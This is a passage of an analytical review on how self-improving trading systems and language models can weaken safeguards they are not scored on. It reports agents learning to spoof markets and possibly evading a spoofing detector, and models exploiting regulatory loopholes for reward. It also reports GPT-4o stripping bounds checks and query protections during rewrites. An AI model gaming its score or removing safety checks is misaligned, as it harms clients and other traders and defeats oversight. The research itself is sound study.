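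Kvasiuk and colleagues rely mainly on the 2025 results to rule out overfitting. The starting strategy earned 57% as much in the shorter 2025 period as in 2024, so overfitting isn't needed to explain a fall of about that size. Claude Code's version earned 58% as much, and MadEvolve's earned between 49% and 54% as much when the tool edited only the strategy. When MadEvolve also edited the forecaster's inputs, the figure was 39%, which suggests some overfitting.

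At one point in that last run, the version with the highest 2024 profit lost money on the 2025 data. A version that did well in both years replaced it 26 programs later. A firm that had stopped the loop before that replacement would have deployed a losing strategy with an excellent backtest.

They also compared the evolved strategy with a random search, in which each round's profit is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the starting strategy's $82,600, with a standard deviation of $17,200. The best of 335 draws should average no more than about $141,000, and the evolved strategy made $1.85 million. But the standard deviation is based on the starting strategy, and the evolved strategy traded about 15 times as much, so its lucky gains would also be larger. The rise in the Sharpe ratio on 2025 data, from 3.82 to 5.65, is better evidence because scaling up every trade would not produce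 it.

Neither check can detect a mistake in the simulator, because the backtests for both years use it. Kvasiuk and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their results would transfer directly to live trading.

### What the other systems rewrite

Sharma and Shroff (2026), in *AlgoEvolve*, use two nested loops. In the inner loop, a language model rewrites trading strategies in Python, using the two best and two worst from the previous round as examples. Each strategy's score combines its total return with the share of assets on which it beats the market median. In the outer loop, a second language model revises part of the prompt that guides this search. After each inner run, it receives a report on the results and changes one of four instructions, which cover how boldly to edit, what to focus on, what to avoid and how to reason.

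The list of things to avoid includes using information from the future. The outer loop can rewrite that list, and its performance report flags a high failure rate as a possible sign that the constraints are too strict. The search can therefore relax its own rules, although a separate, fixed prompt still defines the data, the permitted code libraries and the output format. Sharma and Shroff do not report any case of the search dropping an important rule.

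Sharma and Shroff report a headline annualised Sharpe ratio of 5.60 for the best prompt their search selected. The average across prompts was about 1.21, and they caution that 5.60 does not represent average performance in use. In their main comparison, the inner loop alone had a Sharpe ratio of 5.71 and a mean daily return of 0.10%, against 0.31% for the full system. The outer loop therefore appears to have increased returns without improving them relative to risk, though the tests covered only 20 to 30 trading days.

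*EVOQUANT* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a user's existing strategies and divides each into layers for signals, risk rules, position sizes, entries and exits. A language model diagnoses a weakness and proposes edits, and a separate program tests them. An edited strategy can replace the old one only if it runs correctly, makes enough trades, keeps its losses from a peak within a limit, and does not differ too much from the original. It must then score well enough on returns and risk.

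The Sharpe ratio improved for all seven strategies that Mao and colleagues tested, although one Bitcoin strategy still lost money. The test period was partly exposed to the system, because the prompt that asks the language model for a diagnosis includes the strategy's Sharpe ratio from that period. In an experiment on one strategy, random edits produced about two-thirds of the full system's improvement in the Sharpe ratio. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the component that decides which edits to adopt. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from selecting edits well, even when the edits are random.

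*EvolveTrade* by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) describes a trading agent that manages a simulated portfolio of 15 large US stocks, using tools to fetch prices, search for news and run code. Every five trading days, a second agent reads the trading agent's decisions, its reasons for them and the resulting returns, then rewrites the trading agent's instructions. The language model's weights and the tools stay the same. The new instructions take effect immediately, without a backtest.

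One such change helped the agent avoid a large loss in January 2025. Under its revised rules for position sizes, it held 2.9% of its portfolio in the chipmaker Nvidia, while an agent with fixed instructions held 10.7%. Nvidia fell 17% on the next trading day. Overall results were mixed, with EvolveTrade earning the highest return among the language-model agents in three of six month-long tests. In April 2026 it returned 3.69%, while a simpler agent with fixed instructions returned 11.64%.

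### Which of these count as self-modification?

| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | How a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MadEvolve | Marked parts of a strategy's code | The language models, search procedure and simulator | A backtest scores it and the database stores it |
| AlgoEvolve | Strategy code and the prompt that guides the search | The language models and a separate system prompt | The best-scoring strategies and prompts survive |
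| EvoQuant | An existing strategy, plus a record of past edits | The language model and the tests | It passes the tests and scores high enough |
| EvolveTrade | The trading agent's instructions | The language model, tools and editing instructions | It applies from the next five-day period |

MadEvolve does not clearly qualify as self-modifying, because the strategies can't edit themselves and the program that edits them never changes.

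AlgoEvolve modifies itself in one respect, by changing the prompt that guides its later edits. The finished strategies are ordinary Python programs, though, and can't continue the process once they start trading. EvoQuant has a weaker form of self-modification, since its record of which edits worked and which failed influences its later proposals.

EvolveTrade is the closest of the four to a trading system that rewrites itself while it operates, if the agent doing the editing counts as part of the system. It still falls short of Lin and colleagues' conditions for a self-evolving agent because its developers decide when to make changes, even though the system selects the changes itself.

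A firm looking for weaknesses in its strategy may not care about these distinctions, because a missing check is just as dangerous if a separate program removed it. It matters more which parts of the strategy the edits can change and what kinds of opening they might leave.

### Software weaknesses

The most familiar kind of opening is a fault in code or settings that lets bad data or commands through, such as the missing authenticity check in the example program. The MadEvolve experiments contain a milder case, in the rule that shrinks positions when price data are out of date. In simplified form, the starting strategy multiplies its target position by

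1 − min(*L*, *F*)/*F*

where *L* is the age of the data in minutes and *F* is a setting. The default for *F* is 10. Data that are five minutes old therefore halve the target, and data that are ten minutes old reduce it to zero.

In a separate experiment, Kvasiuk and colleagues used Optuna, a standard optimisation tool with no language model, to tune this setting and seven others for maximum profit in 2024. Optuna set *F* to 57.9 minutes with the original forecaster and 38.4 with an evolved one. With *F* at 57.9 minutes, the strategy still targets 83% of its usual position when its data are ten minutes old. If someone could delay the data feed, the program would keep trading on an outdated forecast when it should be closing its positions.

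The tuning had no such purpose. If the historical data contained few delays, this setting would have had little effect on profit, and the selected value might be close to arbitrary. Kvasiuk and colleagues do not report how often delays occurred. The change weakens a safeguard, but the weakness may not be exploitable, because an attacker would also need a way to interfere with the feed.

The published starting code had a related weakness before any tuning. It assumes that the data are current if the feed doesn't give their age. Optimisation can therefore inherit a poor safeguard, as well as make an existing one worse.

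### Behaviour that others can predict or trigger

A program can run as intended and still be exploitable if another trader can work out how it will react. One of MadEvolve's evolved strategies raises its per-minute trading limit when its forecast is strong, up to about 16 times the base value. Anyone who could create a false but strong signal would get a much larger trade out of the program than before. In the published code, the $100,000 cap, which the edits can't change, would still limit each order.

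Some researchers have deliberately tried to create false signals using adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause a model to make a mistake. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues tested them on three neural networks that predict whether a share price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. The networks used real price data for S&P 500 shares and, without an attack, predicted the direction correctly about two-thirds of the time.

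An attacker in this setting has to act before knowing what prices will do. By the time someone has calculated the right change for one moment, the market has moved on. Nehemya and colleagues therefore looked for a single change that would work at many different times. If *f* is the prediction model, *x* is a recent price history and *y* is the prediction the attacker wants, the aim is to find a change *v* such that

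*f*(*x* + *v*) = *y*

for as many price histories as possible, while keeping *v* small enough to look like a normal fluctuation. They calculated *v* from 120 samples over three trading days in January 2018, then tested it on samples from the following six weeks. They report that it could fool the models on this unseen data, including when the attacker did not know the details of the target model.

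The test samples contained equal numbers of rises and falls, so an unbiased model would predict the attacker's chosen direction about half the time without an attack. The attack matters only if it raises that rate, and only by the amount it raises it. The attacker must also turn the false prediction into a profitable trade.

To carry out the attack, the attacker must control the data that reach the trading program, either by intercepting them or through a dishonest or hacked broker. Checking digital signatures could stop an interceptor. It would stop a dishonest broker only if the exchange itself signed the prices, because a broker could put its own valid signature on false prices.

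An attacker might not need to break into anything if a trading program reads the order book, the list of other traders' offers to buy and sell. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) examines such attacks and notes that others can directly alter the data these models use. Placing an order changes the book, but every price in the program's feed remains genuine. Nehemya and colleagues consider attacks through real orders less practical for heavily traded shares, because the book may change completely before the attacker's orders take effect.

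These experiments show that a model can predict prices reasonably well and still be open to manipulation. None of the target models had rewritten itself, so the experiments do not show that self-modification makes the problem worse.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the same concern in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). He asked whether a tiny change in market prices could abruptly turn a model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", through bad luck or malice. A human supervisor would struggle to tell whether the model had made an error or found something important in the prices.

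Hall also imagined "Flo", a trading algorithm that makes money by predicting what other traders will do. High-frequency trading programs already do some of this, for instance by submitting small orders and observing the response. A program like Flo could find a predictable weakness in a rival's strategy without any person looking for it. Hall's larger worry was that Flo might learn to profit from instability and so amplify a shock to the market.

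He stressed that these were his own views about possible future systems, not a description of current markets. He cited a Dutch regulator's survey, which found that proprietary traders mostly used statistical models simpler than neural networks. In April 2026, the Committee still judged that current use did not pose systemic risk.

Hall suggested that it would be less dangerous to use deep learning to find trading signals and then put those signals into simpler, more predictable algorithms. MadEvolve and AlgoEvolve resemble this approach because they produce code a person can read. But the code may not stay simple. When MadEvolve edited the whole trading strategy, the number of adjustable constants roughly quadrupled.

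### Dependence on the simulator

A strategy can also come to depend on conditions that exist only in its backtest. EvoQuant's simulator leaves out market impact, the tendency of a large order to move the price against whoever places it. Buying twice as much of a rising share there earns twice the profit before fees. In a real market, the order would push up the purchase price, and selling later would push the price down.

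Other traders can make this worse. Hall describes programs that detect a large, persistent order and then trade in the same direction. If a strategy learned to place large orders because its simulator had no market impact, these programs could buy before it finished buying and raise the price it pays. Its backtest would not show the problem. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the missing costs and do not claim that their strategies are ready for live trading.

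MadEvolve does charge for market impact. Its formula charges about $11 for a single $100,000 order if no earlier orders are still affecting the price. The charge rises faster than order size, which discourages extremely large trades. But as in other backtests on recorded prices, no other trader responds to the strategy.

In the simulator, orders also succeed too easily. If the price falls below a buy order's limit at any point in the next minute, the strategy buys the full amount at that limit. On a real exchange, other orders at the same price might be ahead in the queue, and only part of the order might go through.

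Kvasiuk and colleagues' tuning experiment shows how such assumptions can affect what a search selects. One setting controls how far each order sits from the mid price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and sell. With an evolved forecaster, Optuna selected the smallest distance allowed, one millionth of the price. For Bitcoin at $60,000, that is six cents, compared with $6 under the default setting. At that distance, almost any dip in price completes a purchase in the simulator.

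Kvasiuk and colleagues interpret the choice as a sign that the forecast is strong but quickly loses value. That may be right, but the choice also fits a simulator that fills orders close to the mid price very easily. In live trading, faster participants could accept the strategy's offers mainly when they expected the price to move against it. The strategy would then complete more of its bad trades than its good ones.

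### Did anyone check the evolved code for security?

None of the four papers presents a security audit of the code or instructions its system produced, though the researchers tested for other problems. AlgoEvolve rejects programs that crash or break its format rules. MadEvolve generates a report that helps researchers judge whether a high-scoring strategy contains a real insight or merely fits past data.

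EvoQuant comes closest to testing for the openings described here. Its score penalises strategies that perform badly when fees rise, when data arrive one time step late, or when their settings change slightly. The delay test might make the system less likely to loosen a rule about old data. The tests don't include forged prices or opponents who adapt.

The evolved strategies may therefore be either more or less secure than the ones they replaced. The clearest sign of a weakened safeguard in these experiments is the change to the rule about old data, and that change came from an ordinary search over eight numbers.

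## Why would maximising profit weaken what profit does not measure?

Security takes up processing time, computing power and engineers' attention that a trading program could use to earn money. If a self-improvement loop scores changes only by profit, it counts any shift of these resources from security to earning as a gain, even when the firm ends up worse off.

### Speed and security on one budget

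Suppose the example program has 10 microseconds to deal with each price message. It spends *y* of them checking the message and has *x* left over as a head start on its rivals, so

x + y = 10

Simulated profit, S(x), rises with the head start, x. Checking time, y, adds nothing to this profit because every price in the backtest is genuine. Since x = 10 − y, the score is S(10 − y), which falls as y rises and is therefore highest at y = 0. This is true whether the last microsecond earns $1,000 a day or one cent. The size of the gain affects how easily a search finds the maximum, but not where the maximum is.

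The firm wants both speed and security. Let the program's value to the firm be

U = 4√x + 3√y

where the square roots mean that each extra microsecond of either is worth less than the one before.

| Head start (x) | Checking time (y) | Value to the firm (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14.1 |
| 6.4 | 3.6 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.6 |

The score rises throughout the table, while the value to the firm rises and then falls. Starting with 8 microseconds of checking was too cautious, so the early edits help the firm. The program stays more valuable than at the start until checking time falls below about a third of a microsecond. Anyone who judged the loop by its first results would have good reason to trust it. A different formula for U would move the turning point, but the score would still peak at zero checking.

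### The general theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a version of this result for any number of attributes. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a machine a score that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, only states *s* with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and raising any attribute moves the state closer to that limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

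Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count. That would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the floor may be acceptable. For instance, if the network card already verified every signature, the firm could accept a trading program that did not check them.

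Their second theorem gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of value *u*, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch off to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then however low a value someone names, full optimisation of any incomplete score will end at or below it, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

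Diminishing returns are the usual reason for it to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or how much value the person gets from spending a little more of the budget on it. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of budget per unit.

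Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system's score counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. They tried every pair of attributes as the score, and each pair eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

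The first theorem fits trading better than the second. An authenticity check can't get weaker once it is gone, and a thief can't take more than the account holds or can borrow, so the loss has a limit. How much the firm loses at that limit depends on its business, not on the theorem. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also mentions a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

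### Where the theorem stops applying

The argument depends on security checks taking up time that the system could otherwise use for trading. If a separate chip checked signatures while the main processor prepared the order, removing the check would save no time, so it would not raise the score that guides the search.

It also assumes that the optimisation runs to completion. A loop that stopped at the second or third row of the table above would leave the firm better off than it was at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting optimisation power for this reason. It is hard to know when to stop, because the score does not show when further optimisation starts to leave the firm worse off.

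Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the problem disappears if the machine must leave the missing attributes exactly as they were. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, provided that the score values the included attributes as the person does. For the trading program, this would mean improving speed without spending less time on checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it is hard to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes in this way.

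Another remedy is to change the score as circumstances change. In the example, the sensitivity of speed is 2/√x and that of security is 1.5/√y. These start at 1.41 and 0.53, so a score that counts only speed makes sense at first. Both reach 0.79 when the head start is 6.4 microseconds, and the firm should then stop the loop or start scoring security. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated adjustments like this guarantee improvement if the machine moves slowly enough between reviews, but a loop as fast as MadEvolve's would try about 1,600 versions in a day.

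Putting everything into the score from the start would avoid the problem, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that this is routinely impossible, for much the same reasons that business contracts never cover every eventuality. A complete contract would cost too much to write, if anyone could write it at all. A firm would have to list every property its program needs to keep, including those nobody has thought about because the code has always had them.

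### What happens to an individual safeguard

The theorem describes the end result of a search. During the search, whether each safeguard is kept depends on how removing it affects the score.

If removing something raises the score, as removing the authenticity check does, a search that tries the edit will keep it. Even a one-cent gain is enough, because a backtest on recorded prices gives the same result every time.

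Some safeguards have no effect on the score. Suppose the program has a rule that cancels all its orders if the exchange closes in an emergency, and no such closure occurred during the backtest period. Deleting the rule would not change the score, so it may survive for years or disappear in a rewrite that also improves the forecaster.

Such losses can add up. Suppose each accepted edit has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, a figure invented for illustration. The rule would then have a 79% chance of surviving 23 edits, the number of successive edits that led to MadEvolve's best strategy. It would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 edits and a 5% chance of surviving 300. A later edit could restore the rule, but there are far more ways to break a working check than to write one by accident. Numerical settings are different because they can become safer as easily as less safe. The data-age setting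 that Optuna loosened may be an example.

The remedy of adjusting the score does not cover this kind of drift, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an "efficient" machine, which gives up an attribute the score omits only to gain something the score measures. Without this assumption, the machine might sacrifice a great deal of security for almost no speed, and the only safe policy in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

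A safeguard that raises the score usually survives. If the price history contains some garbled messages, a program without a check will trade on them and lose money in the backtest. The search will then favour a check, but it might replace the signature test with a rule that ignores any price more than 5% away from the last one. This rule takes almost no time and catches the garbled prices, so it scores better than the signature test, but it would accept a forged price that was 2% too high.

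### An edit that earns $200 a day

Suppose that removing the authenticity check earns the firm an extra $200 a day. Without the check, there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone successfully forges a price, which costs the firm $1 million. The expected change in daily profit is

$200 − 0.001 × $1,000,000 = −$800

A backtest without attackers shows a gain of $200 a day, and live trading will probably show the same gain for a long time. The firm has about a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of getting through 250 trading days without an attack. If it does, it finishes the year $50,000 ahead, and its live results appear to confirm the backtest. On average, though, it loses $200,000 over the year, or about $177,000 if it restores the check after the first attack.

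More trading experience does not help much. The edit breaks even when the daily chance of an attack is 0.02%, or one attack every 5,000 trading days. To be 95% confident from its own record that the true chance was lower, the firm would need about 15,000 trading days, or 60 years, without an attack. A longer backtest can expose a strategy that overfits past prices, but it still leaves out the cost of attacks if the added history contains no attackers.

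If 100 firms made this edit, and attacks were independent and the risk constant, about 78 would be ahead after a year, and their rivals might copy them. Those assumptions favour the firms, because a thief who profited from one missing check would probably look for others.

### Would a profit-maximiser protect itself?

An obvious objection is Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving system would fix its own weaknesses. In the example, keeping the check is worth $800 a day on average, so a system with an accurate estimate of the odds would keep it.

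The objection is correct when the evaluation includes attacks and the owner bears the losses. A firm could include attacks by subtracting the expected cost of forgery from the score of any version without a working check. Its estimate of that cost could be up to about five times too low, because any figure above 0.02% a day would make removing the check unprofitable. Security would then be part of the score, and the theorem would no longer apply to it.

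Someone has to think of a weakness before they can put a price on it. Past trading data may not reveal it, even if the data comes from a market where attackers are active. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% each day, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 days of data contain none. Everitt and colleagues describe a perfectly rational agent that avoids this problem because it already knows how each edit will change its later behaviour. They say future work should replace this assumption with an ability to learn those consequences.

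The owner may also escape part of the loss. Suppose the firm has only $150,000 of its own money at risk, and its clients and creditors would absorb the rest of the $1 million. Attacks then cost the firm an average of $150 a day, less than the $200 it earns by removing the check. The firm gains $50 a day, while its clients and creditors lose $850. Even with perfect knowledge, a system that maximised the firm's profit would remove the check.

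*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that stop when they run out of resources. The agent does not count losses beyond that point, which fall on the person it works for, so it may take risks that this person would reject. A trading program whose score leaves out losses below a zero balance would have the same reason to ignore any debt it left its owner.

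Losses to other traders are the clearest case, because a firm's profit never includes them except as gains.

### A trading agent that learned to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. A spoofer might buy some shares and then place large orders to buy more at slightly below the market price. Other traders see the apparent demand and bid the price up. The spoofer then sells the shares at the higher price and cancels the orders.

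Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a learning agent would discover this on its own. He simulated a stock market with 1,010 other traders, ten of which were fast programs that predicted prices from the order book. The agent could buy immediately, place a waiting order to buy slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel its orders, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange.

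To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network on sequences of 20 actions by honest traders and by a spoofing program he had written. The network scores each sequence between 0 and 1. On test data of the same kind, it made 37 mistakes in roughly half a million examples.

| Trader | Mean daily profit | Spoofing reading | Mean daily result of the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
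| Learner unable to place waiting orders or cancel | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Unconstrained learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with a changed reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with reranked actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The unconstrained learner learned to spoof and earned more from it than the fixed spoofing rules did. It had no instruction to mislead anyone, and each of its actions was acceptable on its own.

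Byrd then reduced the reward for profits that looked like the result of spoofing. If *r* is the profit from closing a position and Θ is the detector's reading for the last 20 actions, the new reward is

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

A profit of $1,000 with a reading of 0.9 therefore counts as only $100. This change cut the average reading from 0.755 to 0.072 and cost the agent about two-thirds of its profit. Another method, which did not change the reward but made suspicious actions less likely, had a similar effect.

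Byrd used the same detector to guide the agent and to test the result, so a low reading may mean that the agent stopped spoofing or that it found a version the detector misses. The last column of the table gives some reason to suspect the latter, because the order-book traders still lost about 50 times as much to the retrained agents as to the honest ones. Some of the difference may come from legitimate use of waiting orders, which the restricted learner could not place. Byrd acknowledges that his method can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises.

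The experiment also bears on the objection about self-protection, because it shows that a risk can be worth taking even when its losses count fully against the reward. The unconstrained learner had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd suggests probably occurred when other traders accepted orders that it had meant to cancel. Even with these losses included, spoofing was more profitable on average.

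Byrd's result is stronger evidence than some earlier work because his agent had to combine ordinary actions into a manipulative strategy. In the simulation from *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), manipulation also produced the fastest growth, but the agent's list of possible actions already included "manipulative buy" and "manipulative sell". Byrd's agent also had some help, because it chose from the same actions as the fixed spoofing rules, which guaranteed that a successful spoofing strategy was available to it.

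*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also describes an agent that was trained to maximise profit and learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a model that learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as legitimate market making, which means continuously offering to buy and sell.

US law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel an order, and Byrd notes that official guidance excludes merely reckless trading from spoofing. An agent that spoofed without anyone intending it might therefore not break the rule. This is close to the scenario's claim about intent, but the harm is different, because spoofing takes money from other traders and does not in itself leave the spoofer open to attack. Byrd's agent also learned which actions to take by ordinary reinforcement learning, without editing its code.

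### Loopholes in written rules

Language models can also find gaps in a score. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed by amendment, and removed those amendments. A model read the rules and the scoring criteria, wrote a strategy, and received a higher reward if the strategy scored well in the simulation. Its instructions did not mention loopholes.

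The researchers matched the model's strategies to the removed amendments. With reinforcement learning, the model found loopholes that matched 61.25% of the amendments. The same number of strategies sampled from the untrained model matched 53.75%, so most of the discoveries needed no training. Training had no consistent advantage over sampling on the invented rule systems, and it did worse in the fictional settings (52.1% against 60.6%).

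The set-up also gave the model a strong incentive to keep finding new loopholes. Whenever a strategy succeeded, the simulation added a rule against it, much as a regulator closes loopholes one at a time, and any later strategy that broke this rule earned nothing.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by up to 20. This delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. A likely reason is that a penalty applies only to outcomes that the criteria already count. A strategy that avoids all of those outcomes has a penalty of zero, which is still zero when multiplied by 20. For a trading firm, larger penalties for known kinds of loss would therefore do little about a weakness that never appears in the evaluation.

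When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage. Language models ran the simulation and judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole, although the judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases.

### Edits that damage the ability to learn

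A self-modifying system must also be able to learn from new evidence, and its score may not measure that ability either. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), earlier titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, studies edits that improve a system's results on the data it has but make it less able to draw reliable conclusions from data in general.

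Their example is a program that fits a curve to separate two kinds of point on a line. It makes the curve more complicated by adding a term whenever this raises its score. For a trading forecaster, the points might be past market conditions, each followed by a rise or a fall in price. A curve with 20 terms can fit any pattern of rises and falls across 20 different points, including one produced by tossing coins. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the forecaster has learned anything.

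The VC dimension of a family of models, a standard measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of points that the family can fit in every possible pattern. Wang and colleagues prove that the system can learn reliably from a finite amount of data, whatever the data's source, if and only if the VC dimension of the collection of all models it could reach through its own edits is finite. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough, because the collection can be more flexible than any single version.

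They propose accepting an edit only if it passes two tests. The new version must stay within a family of models whose flexibility is capped in advance, and its error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is a chosen margin and ε allows for luck. Up to a constant factor,

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

where K is the cap, δ is the accepted chance of being misled and n is the number of validation examples.

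This is a demanding test for a trading system. If the constant is 1, K is 10, δ is 5% and n is 10,000, ε is about 0.036. If the system's forecaster predicted the direction of prices correctly 52% of the time, the system could accept an edit only if it raised that accuracy above 59%. Reducing the required gain to one percentage point would take about 520,000 examples. Most of the small improvements that trading firms look for would fail the test, including some real ones.

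The theorem assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, which is untrue of markets. Its guarantee of reliability covers the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that very flexible models often work well in practice. Their proof that a system will destroy its ability to learn also assumes a score that directly rewards added flexibility. With an ordinary profit score, the theorem shows only that nothing prevents this unless someone caps the system's flexibility.

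*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper that builds on this work, applies the idea to human correction. Feedback from people is also data, so a system that has become too flexible may comply with each correction without learning the general lesson. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. In the trading example, engineers might respond to a forgery by adding that day's messages to the training data. A sufficiently flexible forecaster could memorise the day, score perfectly on it, and still trade on the next forged price.

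## Does repeated optimisation make code less secure?

A compiler translates the code a programmer writes into instructions a processor can run. Most compilers also optimise the program by rearranging or deleting instructions to make it faster. Although a compiler has no goals and learns nothing, it can remove a safeguard because the safeguard has no effect that the compiler must preserve.

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes a program that reads a secret key, uses it, and then overwrites it with zeros so that nobody can find it in memory later. The program never reads those zeros. An optimisation called dead store elimination deletes instructions that store a value nothing will read, so it deletes the instructions that write the zeros. GCC, a widely used compiler, does this by default when optimisation is on. The program's output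 stays the same, but the key remains in memory, where someone who exploits a weakness elsewhere in the program could read it.

### Correct and still less secure

Dead store elimination is not a bug. Researchers have proved it correct, in the sense that an observer can't tell the original program from the optimised one. For every run π of either program, there must be a run τ of the other for which

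obs(π) = obs(τ)

where obs stands for what the observer can see. In the usual proofs, the observer sees the state of the program but not the state of the machine underneath. An attacker may also see leftover memory, or measure how long a calculation takes. Once obs includes those things, the two versions are no longer equivalent. A backtest has a similar limit, because the only thing it observes is simulated profit.

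In another of their examples, a program multiplies the number of items by the size of each item to work out how much memory to request. If the result is too big for its variable, it can wrap round to a small number, so the programmer adds a check for this. The C language standard leaves such an overflow undefined, which allows compilers to treat it as impossible and delete the check.

These deletions happen in real software. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 4,827 bug reports and patches that looked relevant, and found 122 security bugs that correct compiler optimisations had introduced. In 60 of them, the compiler had eliminated security-related code. In one case, it removed a memory wipe from the Linux kernel's random number generator. The developers replaced the wipe with a function meant to survive optimisation, then had to patch that function twice, once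 because of the compiler GCC and once because of another compiler, Clang. The study can't show how common these deletions are, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

Developers can avoid the problem by turning optimisation off, but D'Silva and colleagues cite a slowdown of about fivefold, which few trading firms would accept.

A compiler must at least preserve a program's defined behaviour, but a language model can change that behaviour when it rewrites code, even if instructed not to.

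### Ten rounds of "improvement"

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short C and Java programs for security-critical jobs, such as validating login tokens. Scanning tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in them. The researchers gave each program to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to improve the code. They then fed each result back with a similar request, for ten rounds in total, without human correction. They used four kinds of request, which produced 40 chains and 400 versions. After each round, they checked the code for vulnerabilities with scanners and by hand.

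| Request | Vulnerabilities | Critical | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 | Memory safety (43%) |
| Add features | 158 | 29 | Concurrency (30%) |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | Cryptography (21%) |
| "Make it better" | 67 | 14 | Input validation (30%) |

Requests for features led to the most vulnerabilities overall, and requests for efficiency led to the most critical ones. Of the four kinds of request, efficiency is the closest to what a trading loop rewards. Efficiency requests produced nearly twice as many vulnerabilities as the vague request to make the code better, which suggests that the number of vulnerabilities depends partly on the goal of the rewriting.

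The best-known result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears only in the paper's abstract and can't be an increase over the original programs, which had no known vulnerabilities. The average number of vulnerabilities per version is more informative. It rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. About a third of the final average was therefore already present in the first rounds. Some of the apparent gradual decay may just be GPT-4o writing insecure code from its first edit.

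GPT-4o introduced flaws even in rounds where it was asked to improve security. It sometimes replaced standard encryption routines with its own, or added layers of protection that did not work together properly. Only 27% of these rounds made the code more secure on balance, though experts had already vetted the code, which left little room for improvement.

### A memory function that got faster

One of the chains began with a function that allocated memory safely. The requests were for more speed and lower memory use with the same functionality. In the first round, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing outside its allocated memory. The function would behave as before on ordinary input, so the edit resembles the compiler's deletion of the key wipe.

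The first edit removed a protection to save time, whereas the later flaws came with new code. By round three the code reused memory in unsafe ways, and by round five it had buffers that could fail when two parts of the program used them at once. In round seven, GPT-4o wrote its own memory manager, which sometimes used memory it had already released. In round ten, it added complicated address calculations that risked writing past the end of a buffer.

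A model can also remove a safeguard without being asked to make code faster. In a chain that asked only for general improvement, GPT-4o simplified a database function in the second round and removed its parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from database commands. An attacker could then hide a command in the input. Optimisation pressure is a poor explanation for this loss, because nothing in the request favoured removing the queries.

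### Larger chains and newer models

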